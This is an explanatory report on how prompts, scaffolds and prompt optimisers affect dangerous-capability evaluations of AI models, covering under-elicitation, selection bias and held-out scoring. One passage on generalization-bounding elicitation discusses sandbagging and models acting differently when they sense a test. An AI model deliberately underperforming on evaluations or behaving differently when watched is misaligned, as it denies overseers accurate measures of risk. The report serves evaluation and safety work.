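# Choosing prompts and scaffolds to measure dangerous capabilities across mixed task sets

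## What it means to elicit a dangerous capability, and why mixed task sets are hard

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping an amateur make a weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, which take in text (the prompt) and produce text in reply. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, often before a model's release, and usually compare the score with a threshold. A model that scores below the threshold can be released with ordinary protections, while one that scores above it may need stronger safeguards, be limited to vetted users, or stay unreleased.

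An evaluation score is evidence about a capability, which here means what a model can do on a kind of task when its user makes the best realistic use of it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists four steps for using such scores to assess risk. The evaluator picks a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden openings for an attacker) a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, draws out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the original risk. The third step, elicitation, is the effort to bring out a trained model's ability through prompts, tools, extra software, repeated attempts or further training. If elicitation goes badly, the extrapolation starts from a score that is too low.

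Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match it both to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models extend to recalling a model, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as their start date.

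### Why a low score is hard to read

When a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it shows that it has the capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence because the test may be at fault. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. With the same prompts and scoring rule, one model scored 0.08 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the software stopped each reply after eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18 percent when the limit was 1,024. Under the eight-token limit, almost every reply ended before it reached an answer.

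The score of 0.08 percent clearly doesn't reflect that model's ability in mathematics, but milder versions of the same fault are harder to spot. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports finding refusals and faulty tool use among 6,390 transcripts of its own automated safety tests. A refusal is scored as a failure, but it is weak evidence that the model could not have done the task.

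A poor prompt has the same effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a prompt poorly suited to a model shows little about what the model could do with a suitable one. When the measured score is below what the model could reach with realistic effort, the error is called under-elicitation. The Network also warns of the opposite error, in which evaluators keep adjusting a prompt until the score rises and may end up with one that fits the test questions and little else.

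An evaluator can't always tell which of these has happened. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) deals with tests in which the evaluator gives a model increasing amounts of computation per task. If the score barely moves, the score alone doesn't show whether the model has hit a real limit or the test procedure is failing to bring out something that a different use of the same computation would reveal.

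### The means of elicitation, and what they are worth

Evaluators have six main ways to raise a model's performance after its training:

- Instructions tell the model how to go about the task. The best-known example is asking it to reason step by step before it answers.
- Demonstrations are solved examples in the prompt, such as three worked physics problems placed ahead of the new one.
- Tools let the model do things that text alone does not allow. With a calculator, it no longer has to do long multiplication in prose.
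- A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps (some sources say "harness"). AutoGPT, a program from 2023, had the model GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, store the list, and work through it.
- Repeated attempts give the model several tries at one problem. If fifty tries end in "5" and twenty in "4", the evaluator submits "5".
- Fine-tuning is a short spell of extra training. Researchers once taught GPT-3 to use a web browser by training it on about 6,200 examples of people doing so.

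Only fine-tuning changes the model itself. The others leave it as it was and change what surrounds it.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, AISI stated that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute (the total computation used to build a model) would. AISI credits the figure only to "research". It probably comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues published in December 2023, because the range matches the headline of Epoch AI's summary of that paper.

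Davidson and Denain's team proposed a common unit for gains on different benchmarks, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with an enhancement such as demonstrations, and a model without the enhancement would have needed an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a few demonstrations beat the 175-billion-parameter version without any on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the gain was at least 175/6.7, or about 26.

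The team did this for fourteen techniques. Most came out above 5 and some above 20, so twenty is no ceiling.

These multiples deserve some caution. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, whose authors had reason to pick benchmarks on which their methods did well. A gain can also look large because extra training did little to improve scores on that benchmark, so any alternative looks good by comparison. When they re-estimated the value of step-by-step reasoning with data from more recent models, the gains shrank. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the techniques include fine-tuning and tools, so the range doesn't show how much a good prompt would help a 2026 model.

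The gains were also uneven, which matters more for mixed test suites. The demonstrations that produced a 26-fold gain on SuperGLUE produced about a 2-fold gain on two other question-answering benchmarks. Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, gained a factor of more than 20 on arithmetic and factual questions but nothing on translation.

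### Whose behaviour the score has to bound

Redwood Research separates two purposes that elicitation can serve, and they call for different evidence.

Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. A red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for that adversary. Whether the limit holds depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the adversary's. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. They are not more skilled than every programmer on the internet, but they can read about better techniques that outsiders publish.

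Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerous a model's own conduct might be if inputs after release unlock behaviour that the tests never brought out. The main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Choosing prompts mainly serves human-bounding elicitation. An evaluator who tries forty prompts and keeps the best does what a determined user would do. On its own, the best result shows only that the model can do at least this well. It becomes an upper limit on what real users could get from the model once the evaluator can argue that they would search no better.

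Prompting can serve the other purpose only when combined with a good deal of other work. Redwood describes an evaluator who prompts a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. The evaluator must list the ways the model might underperform, argue that the helpful-only training removed most of them, and then show separately that the rest, above all sandbagging, are unlikely. Better wording doesn't help with any of these steps. The last step is also difficult, because the International Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model which never mentions being tested may still have noticed. So comparing ways of choosing prompts mainly shows how well each one imitates a capable human user.

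### Why one instruction does not suit every task

Many test suites are mixed task sets, whose tasks require different skills, formats or strategies. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of three kinds of task: multiple-choice science questions, short coding problems graded by running tests on the model's code, and long agentic tasks, in which the model takes dozens of actions on a computer to reach a goal. An evaluator tries three instructions. The invented figures below show the percentage of tasks the model solves.

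| Instruction | Science | Coding | Agentic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step, then answer with one letter | 80 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Write the program, run it, fix what fails | 55 | 60 | 15 | 43 |
| Make a plan, keep notes, continue until you have checked the goal | 65 | 45 | 40 | 50 |

The instruction to answer with one letter suits the science questions, because the grader checks for a letter. On a coding problem, it makes the model return a letter when the grader needs a program, and on an agentic task it ends the run at the first message. The planning instruction keeps the agent working on an agentic task, but on a science question the model may spend its whole token budget on a plan and never give a letter.

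If the evaluator has to use one instruction throughout, the planning instruction gives the highest average, 50. Using the best instruction for each kind of task would raise the average to 60. Safety decisions rarely depend on the average, so a ten-point gap that might look tolerable can still matter. If the threshold were 50 percent on the coding problems, the model would pass as safe with a score of 45 under the planning instruction, even though it scores 60 under the coding instruction.

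Compute limits cause the same unevenness in real suites. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI found that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. One of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the budget above the usual amount made no difference. AISI had already noted in its elicitation protocol that current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks.

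### One prompt, several, or one for each task

An evaluator with a mixed suite has three broad options. They can use the same global prompt for all tasks, clustered prompts that are each written or optimised for one group of similar tasks, or a separate prompt for each task. In each case, a person or a prompt optimiser can write the prompts. A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes prompts, scores them on sample tasks and keeps the best.

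Using a global prompt, meaning the same prompt for every task, takes little effort. But it is a poor model of a skilled attacker, who would adapt the prompt to the task.

Clustered prompts come closer to what such an attacker would do, but they need a router, a rule that assigns each new task to a group and its prompt. A router can choose the wrong prompt if it relies on surface features, which are properties of a task's wording, topic or format that do not determine which ability the task needs. For example, a router that relies on vocabulary will send a multiple-choice question about Python code to the coding prompt, and the model will write a program instead of the answer letter the grader checks for.

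Writing a separate prompt for every task risks giving the model part of the solution. If a hacking exercise depends on finding a weakness in a login form, and the prompt advises the model to examine that form, the score partly measures what the prompt writer knew. A subtler version of this error, called selection bias, can affect all three options. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score on the same tasks used to choose the prompt will tend to report too high a score. Evaluators usually guard against this by tuning prompts on one set of tasks, the development set, and taking the final score from a held-out set not used for tuning.

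A faithful estimate is a score close to the model's real capability on the intended tasks, neither too low from weak elicitation nor too high from tuning to the test. It depends on the assumed user, because malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, as AISI notes. A prompt that only a specialist could write is therefore a fair test for some threats but not others. The estimate also depends on the date, since someone may find a better technique after release. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues advise evaluators to treat any measured capability as a lower bound and to leave a safety buffer by acting at a level below the truly dangerous one. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts. But using the same buffer for the whole suite assumes that the evaluator has elicited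 capability about equally well on each kind of task, and a global prompt gives little reason to believe that.

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of global and clustered prompts in a dangerous-capability evaluation. A more fundamental problem is that checking whether an estimate is accurate requires knowing the model's real capability by some other means, and for most models nobody does.

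## Theory: what one prompt, several prompts and a prompt per task can measure

If an evaluator knew how often a model succeeds on every task with every prompt, choosing between a global prompt, clustered prompts and a prompt for each task would be simple arithmetic, and a prompt for each task would always score highest. In practice, evaluators have to estimate success rates from a limited number of test runs, and a prompt for each task can then give the worst estimate of the three. Derivations and worked examples without a named source are original, and their inputs are invented.

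### Three scores from one pool of prompts

Take a fixed pool of candidate prompts and a suite of N tasks. Write s(p, i) for the probability that the model solves task i when it receives prompt p. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, define a prompt's quality in much the same way, as its expected score over both the tasks and the randomness in the model's replies. An evaluator could try to measure any of these:

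- The global score G is the highest average that any single prompt reaches on the whole suite: G = maxₚ (1/N) Σᵢ s(p, i).
- The clustered score C uses the best prompt for each cluster. If cluster k holds a share wₖ of the tasks, and sₖ(p) is the average of s(p, i) over those tasks, then C = Σₖ wₖ maxₚ sₖ(p).
- The per-task score T uses the best prompt for each task: T = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ s(p, i).

These always satisfy G ≤ C ≤ T. Using the prompt that achieves G in every cluster gives a weighted sum of exactly G, and switching to a better prompt in any cluster can only raise that sum, so C is at least G. The same argument, applied to the tasks within each cluster, shows that T is at least C.

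*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves the same kind of ordering for a related problem, choosing between several models for each question. Its best fixed model corresponds to G. Its best rule that sees only the question's cluster corresponds to C and is computed with the same sum. The proof works unchanged if prompts replace models. *One Prompt is not Enough* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2024) states the single-prompt and clustered objectives directly for prompts, as the starting point for an algorithm that groups examples and finds a prompt for each group.

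C equals G only when some prompt does at least as well as every other prompt in every cluster. There is no general reason to expect such a prompt. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017), a paper on tuning the settings of problem-solving programs, warns that there may be no single setting that does well on every problem in a varied set.

The ordering also requires that all three scores use the same pool of prompts. If an evaluator tries 200 candidates for a global prompt but only 20 for each of ten clusters, each cluster's pool is smaller, and C can come out below G. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) points out that many benchmarks give every model the same standard template. These benchmarks don't try to measure G, and the template's true score can't exceed G if the template is in the pool.

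Most published estimates of these gaps come from choosing between models. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran fourteen models on 294 questions of seven types. The best single model answered 249 correctly, using the best model for each type would have raised that to 268, and 280 questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Choosing a model by question type alone would therefore close 19 questions of the 31-question gap. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer to prompts, because its configurations combine a model with a prompting style, such as showing the model solved examples. The best configuration for each benchmark scored 0.796 on average, and the best single configuration scored 0.776. Neither result measures how far apart G and C are for prompts in a dangerous-capability suite. Lee also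 chose the best models and scored them on the same questions, which inflates the gap for reasons explained below.

### What a router has to get right

Suppose a suite has two equal clusters and the pool has two prompts, with these success rates in percent:

| Prompt | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| The better prompt for each cluster | 80 | 80 | 80 |

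Here G is 60 and C is 80. To collect all of the extra 20 points, the router has to send every task to the right prompt. If it does so for only a fraction r of the tasks in each cluster, the suite score is

80r + 40(1 − r) = 40 + 40r.

This equals the global score of 60 when r = 0.5. With a worse router, the evaluator gets a lower score than with a single prompt.

The break-even accuracy here is only 0.5, the same as a coin flip between two clusters, because A and B are both poor all-round prompts. If we add a prompt that scores 70 on both clusters, the router has to be right 75 percent of the time to match it. In general, the break-even accuracy is (G − m)/(h − m), where h is the average score with the right prompt, m is the average score with a wrong one, and G is the global score. In the earlier example with science, coding and agentic tasks, the right prompts averaged 60, the wrong ones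 averaged about 31, and the planning prompt scored 50 on its own. The router would need to be right about 66 percent of the time, twice the rate of random guessing among three clusters.

The formula assumes that the router makes mistakes equally often in every cluster. A router that sends every task to prompt A is also right half the time and averages 60, but it scores only 40 on cluster 2.

Experiments with routers have been discouraging, although they again involved choosing between models. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that many reach about the same accuracy, far below that of a perfect choice. Shihab and colleagues tested routers with eight models, and the best one that saw only the question recovered between 7.5 and 14.4 percent of the gap between the best fixed model and a perfect choice. Those routers had to predict which model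 would succeed on a given question. Telling a multiple-choice question from a programming exercise is much easier, so routers for clustered prompts may do better, at least when the clusters follow visible differences in format.

### Why the winning prompt looks too good

So far we have assumed that the success rates are known. In practice, the evaluator has to pick the prompt with the highest score on the development set, which introduces selection bias because that score is partly luck.

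Suppose there are 200 development tasks and 20 candidate prompts, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Each prompt's measured score then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate. The highest score therefore overstates that prompt's success rate by nearly 7 percentage points on average.

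If we split the 200 tasks into four clusters of 50 and choose the highest-scoring prompt in each, each score rests on a quarter of the tasks, which doubles its standard deviation and therefore the bias.

| Clusters | Tasks in each | Standard deviation of one prompt's score | Average excess of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 4 | 50 | 7.1 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 20 | 11.2 points | 21 points |

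Averaging over the clusters doesn't reduce the bias. Ordinary measurement errors partly cancel in an average because some are positive and some negative, but here the evaluator has picked a lucky score in every cluster, so the errors tend to be positive. For equal clusters, the bias grows with the square root of their number. With ten clusters, the evaluator would report about 71 percent for a model that succeeds 50 percent of the time with every prompt in the pool.

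The calculation is a special case of a result that Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* for leaderboards. When several entries are truly tied, the winner's score exceeds its true value, on average, by very nearly the expected maximum of the entries' normally distributed errors, divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

The per-task score is the limiting case, with one task in each cluster. If the evaluator runs each of the 20 prompts once on a task, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a million, so the estimate of T is almost exactly 100 percent. The true T is 50 percent if each prompt has a 50 percent chance on every task, but close to 100 percent if each prompt reliably solves its own half of the tasks and the halves are unrelated. One run per prompt can't distinguish these cases.

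Researchers who choose between algorithms have long faced this problem. Their counterpart of T is the "virtual best solver", which *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) defines by expected performance on each problem. In practice, researchers usually ran each solver once per problem and took the best result. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, instead ran randomised logic solvers 50 times on each problem and found the solver with the best average. They showed that the usual method overstated the number of problems the virtual best solver could solve by about 10 percent.

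The same thing happens with language models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies how many attempts to use on each science problem before taking a majority vote. Choosing the best number for each problem seemed to add 14 points for one model, but the gain is probably about 10 to 12 points when the choice and the scoring use different samples.

### Why the bias is usually smaller than that

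Prompts make correlated errors, since two versions of an instruction tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones. If the development set happens to contain many easy tasks, all the prompts' scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't affect which prompt wins. Selecting the highest-scoring prompt inflates its score only through luck that differs between prompts.

If the results of every pair of prompts have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Suppose any two prompts in the example get the same result on 80 percent of tasks, where independent prompts would agree on 50 percent. Then ρ is 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.63, and the biases for one, four and ten clusters fall from 7, 13 and 21 points to about 4, 8 and 13. If all the prompts passed and failed the same tasks, the bias would be zero and the choice of prompt would not matter.

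A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some systems. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers and found that pairs were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images on average. Independent mistakes would have given 62 percent, so the correlation was about 0.6. Results from rewrites of one prompt are probably at least as correlated, while results from prompts with quite different strategies may be less so.

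Real differences in quality also shrink the bias, because a prompt that is much better than the rest scores highest even without luck. For the two tied leaders among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate an upward bias of only 0.9 points. It would have been about 5 points if all 173 entries had been equally good and independent.

Prompt searches on small development sets still produce large errors. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and kept the best candidate if it beat the current instruction. They also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 16 development questions, the rewrites kept in the first round looked 9.1 points better than they were, close to the 9.0 points that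 a formula of this kind predicted. With 64 questions, the overestimate was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. The formula was accurate only on average, and was several points off for individual models and tasks.

After up to 20 rounds on the same 16 development questions, scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points higher than on unused questions. With 256 development questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The measured gain from GEPA, a prompt optimiser that rewrites a prompt based on its failures, was as much as 26 points too high with 16 questions.

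Hu and Tang tested classification tasks and school mathematics, but not coding or agentic tasks, where results vary more from run to run. Their formula implies a larger bias on coding and agentic tasks if the extra variation differs between prompts.

### What a held-out set repairs

A score from held-out tasks is an unbiased estimate of the chosen prompt's performance, because luck on the development tasks doesn't inflate it. Held-out tasks don't improve the choice of prompt, though, so if the evaluator picked the wrong one, the score still measures only that prompt.

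Let S be the true score of the best prompt in the pool, and let the winner be the prompt with the highest development score. The winner's development score is on average at least S, because it is never lower than the development score of the truly best prompt, which averages S. The winner's held-out score is on average at most S, because no prompt in the pool has a true score above S. So the development score tends to overestimate S, and the held-out score tends to underestimate it.

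For example, suppose that one of 20 prompts truly succeeds 60 percent of the time and the other nineteen 50 percent, again with independent errors:

| Development tasks | Chance of choosing the best prompt | Average development score | Average held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 72 | 52 |
| 200 | 81% | 60 | 58 |

With 20 tasks, the evaluator usually picks a mediocre prompt that scored well by luck. Its development score is 12 points above what the model can do with the best prompt, and its held-out score is 8 points below. Overfitting to the development tasks therefore causes under-elicitation on new ones.

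Hu and Tang measured the same effect with MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches among a set of proposed instructions. With 16 development questions, it found a program that gained 5.8 points on held-out questions about classifying queries, compared with 11.4 points when it had 256. Both held-out figures are fair estimates for their programs, but an evaluator who had only the 16 questions would have underestimated the model's ability by more than five points. On banking queries, the 16-question search returned programs that scored 1.6 points lower than the starting program on average, although their development scores implied a 5-point gain.

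*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a held-out score as an estimate of how well a whole procedure performs, from running a particular search with a particular budget to using the resulting prompt on new tasks. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the score therefore describes what the evaluator's search can find, and an attacker's search may find more.

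Held-out scores are also noisy. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. An evaluator who changes the prompt after seeing the held-out score and then tries again is using the held-out set as a development set.

Clustered prompts make this harder because every cluster needs its own development and held-out tasks. Splitting 200 tasks into ten equal clusters, and each cluster in half, leaves ten tasks for choosing each prompt and ten for scoring it. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) describes ISAC, an older method for tuning problem-solving programs that sets a minimum cluster size and keeps a default configuration as a fallback. An evaluator could likewise set a minimum cluster size and use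 the global prompt for any cluster too small to support its own.

### Averages and danger thresholds

Choosing a prompt by its average score can hide a cluster of tasks on which the model crosses a danger threshold, as it did with the coding problems in the earlier example. A one-point difference in the average is enough for this to happen. Suppose a suite has 40 biology questions, 40 coding problems and 20 network intrusion exercises, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards if the model can complete half of the intrusion exercises.

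| Prompt | Biology | Coding | Intrusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 60 | 20 | 52 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 55 | 51 |

An evaluator who wants the best global prompt picks X, because its average is one point higher. The model then appears far below the intrusion threshold, although prompt Y puts it above. Publishing the results for each cluster wouldn't reveal the problem, because the intrusion score under X really is 20. The evaluator has to search for the best prompt on the intrusion exercises separately.

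Reporting C doesn't solve this either. C is 59 with the best prompt for each cluster, but the intrusion score can't be worked out from C alone. The useful result for safety is the list of cluster scores behind C, each compared with its own threshold.

Checking many clusters separately raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 percent in each of ten clusters, and the evaluator tests it on 20 held-out tasks per cluster with a threshold of 60 percent. Even if the evaluator uses the held-out tasks correctly, the chance that at least one cluster reaches the threshold by luck is about 94 percent. With 200 held-out tasks per cluster, it falls to about 3 percent. A false alarm can be easy to correct, since the evaluator can retest that cluster on fresh tasks, but if an average hides a cluster that is above the threshold, nobody has a reason to retest it.

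### When the prompt contains part of the solution

The risk that a tailored prompt gives away part of the solution is greatest for the per-task score. In the extreme case, the pool contains a prompt for each possible answer, such as "the answer is C", and T is 100 percent for any model that can copy a letter. The per-task score is therefore meaningful only if the prompt writer doesn't know the solutions. Held-out tasks cannot expose the problem, because a prompt written for one task has no other tasks to be tested on. Rerunning the prompt on the same task removes luck from the score but not the effect of the hint.

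Clustered prompts can leak solutions too, especially through solved examples. Wang and colleagues treat these as the part of a prompt that supplies detailed knowledge about a group of tasks, while the instruction gives general guidance. Suppose ten hacking exercises all depend on the same flaw in an old web server. A solved example from one reveals the flaw in the other nine. Scores would also rise on held-out exercises from the same cluster, because they share the flaw. Only exercises built on a different flaw would show that the model had learned a fact about this cluster rather than become better at finding weaknesses.

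An evaluator can roughly estimate the size of the problem by removing the hint and keeping the advice about method. Suppose the model solves 20 percent of the exercises with a plain prompt, 45 percent when the prompt tells it to list the running services and check each one for known flaws, and 70 percent when the prompt also names the flaw. The first gain of 25 points is plausibly elicitation, since the advice would apply to almost any network. The second depends on what the prompt's author knew about these exercises.

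Whether to count those last 25 points depends on the attacker. Someone who already knows about the flaw can describe it in the prompt, so 70 percent is a fair estimate of what that person and the model can do together. To measure how much the model adds, the evaluator would have to compare that figure with what the same person could do without the model.

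## Benchmark experiments that optimise a single prompt

The calculations so far took the pool of prompts as given, but an evaluator can use a prompt optimiser to write the candidates. Researchers have tested optimisers mainly on public question sets, usually with a new search for each benchmark. A benchmark of school mathematics problems contains one kind of task, so its optimised prompt is closer to the prompt for one cluster than to a global prompt for a mixed suite. These experiments show how much a search improves on an ordinary prompt. Only a few used one prompt for many subjects, and none used dangerous tasks.

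### How MIPROv2 searches

MIPROv2 chooses an instruction and a few demonstrations together. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. The optimiser runs the model on training tasks and keeps the runs that score well. These become candidate demonstrations, so the model learns from its own successes.
2. A language model writes several instructions, using a summary of the data, the demonstrations and the results of earlier trials.
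3. The optimiser searches for the best pairing of an instruction with a set of demonstrations.

In the third step, MIPROv2 uses Bayesian search to choose an instruction and a set of demonstrations without testing every pairing. Ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations make 100 pairings, and trying each one on 100 validation tasks (the part of the development set used to compare candidates) would take 10,000 runs. The search tries a few pairings, fits a statistical model that predicts how the others would score, and uses the predictions to decide what to try next. If several pairings with one instruction do well, the search tries that instruction more often. At the end it returns the pairing with the best validation score.

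### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

MIPROv2 learns from scores, which show that an answer was wrong but not why. GEPA also uses written feedback, such as the error messages from a program that failed to run. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, split the development set into tasks that supply feedback and tasks that serve to compare candidates. Each round then goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks.
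2. A language model reads the prompt, the replies, the scores and the written feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the comparison tasks.

The unusual part is how GEPA picks the prompt to rewrite. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and there are five comparison tasks:

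| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | solved | failed | 80% |
| B | failed | failed | failed | solved | solved | 40% |
| C | solved | solved | failed | failed | failed | 40% |

Prompt C solves nothing that A doesn't, so GEPA stops considering it. A and B remain as the Pareto set, which excludes any prompt if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A has the best result on four tasks and B on two (they tie on task 4), so GEPA rewrites A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. B has a poor average, but it solves task 5 in a way that a later rewrite could build on. Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 points when the search always rewrote the prompt with the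 best average.

When the budget runs out, GEPA still returns only the prompt with the highest average on the comparison tasks. In the example, it returns A and the evaluator loses the success on task 5, unless a rewrite has combined the two approaches. The Pareto set contains specialised prompts that could serve different groups of tasks, but GEPA has no router to choose between them and discards them.

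In its developers' tests on six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2, and MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. Differences on a single benchmark are less reliable, because both methods involve chance. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports that test scores on the noisier benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 points across GEPA runs with different random seeds.

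### Most of the gain came from reasoning step by step

Aali and colleagues connected DSPy, the library that contains MIPROv2, to HELM, Stanford's benchmarking system. Two of them also worked on GEPA, another optimiser, so the modest results they found for optimisers don't come from a rival group. They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 Mini, on seven benchmarks of general reasoning, science, mathematics and medicine. They ran each model with five methods: HELM's usual prompt, the same instruction in DSPy's template, that template with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and two optimisers, MIPROv2 and BFRS. BFRS tries random sets of demonstrations and keeps the best. Both optimisers' prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

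The optimisers took their demonstrations from training questions and compared candidate prompts on separate validation questions. They did not use HELM's test questions, so selection bias does not inflate any single method's final score.

| Method | Average accuracy over all models and benchmarks |
|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt | 60.5% |
| DSPy template | 61.4% |
| DSPy template with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
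| Average of the two optimisers | 66.3% |

The headline gain is 6 percentage points, but that figure uses each model's best-scoring method, chosen after the results were known. Step-by-step reasoning alone gives 5.7 points over HELM's prompt, and the optimisers add almost nothing to that. Prompt choice changed the models' rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. Under the best prompts, o3 Mini's average lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank from 6 points to 3, but its lead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

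The published scores give a rough idea of whether each benchmark needs its own method. Picking the best of the five methods for each benchmark, instead of the best one overall, would raise a model's average by only 0.4 to 0.8 points. Even that overstates the gain, because the methods are chosen on the same test scores. But these benchmarks all consist of short questions with checkable answers, and the gain could easily be larger in a suite that also contained agentic tasks.

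Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. Just moving HELM's instruction into DSPy's template raised o3 Mini's GPQA score from 57.6 to 66.6 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 40.4 to 55.8 percent. The same change lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on school mathematics from 84.0 to 77.3 percent. An evaluator who used one fixed template throughout would have under-elicited some of these models by a wide margin on some benchmarks.

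Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and demonstrations fixed on a medical calculation benchmark and switched only step-by-step reasoning on or off to isolate its effect. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3 4B's average score rose from 8.7 to 21.7 percent, and the standard deviation between prompts fell from 3.5 points to 1.0, so the choice of prompt mattered less. However, the study capped replies at under 200 tokens, and models now often reason for thousands of tokens before they answer.

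### A twelve-point drop on a benchmark of many subjects

MMLU-Pro, whose questions cover 14 subjects from law to physics, is the benchmark in this study that most resembles a mixed task set. Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5 percent on it with plain step-by-step prompting. With the prompt that MIPROv2 chose, it scored 56.5 percent, 8 points below its score with HELM's usual prompt.

Overfitting is one possible cause. For MMLU-Pro, the optimiser had only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions, or two to three per subject in each set. DSPy recommends at least 200 examples for MIPROv2. On 35 questions, a prompt's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 8 points. If errors were independent, a prompt with a true accuracy of 56.5 percent would beat one with 68.5 percent about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent on 100 questions. MIPROv2 ran 13 trials, which gave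 worse prompts several chances to score highest by luck.

But the other five models had the same number of questions, and none of them dropped like this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got its best MMLU-Pro score from MIPROv2, and BFRS, working from the same small sets, gave Llama 68.5 percent. A small validation set can explain why the search chose a bad prompt, but not why that prompt was so bad. Perhaps the demonstrations led Llama to write its answers in a form that the grader couldn't parse, or the search was unlucky. Each search ran only once, so repeating it on other splits of the data, and reading the wrong answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

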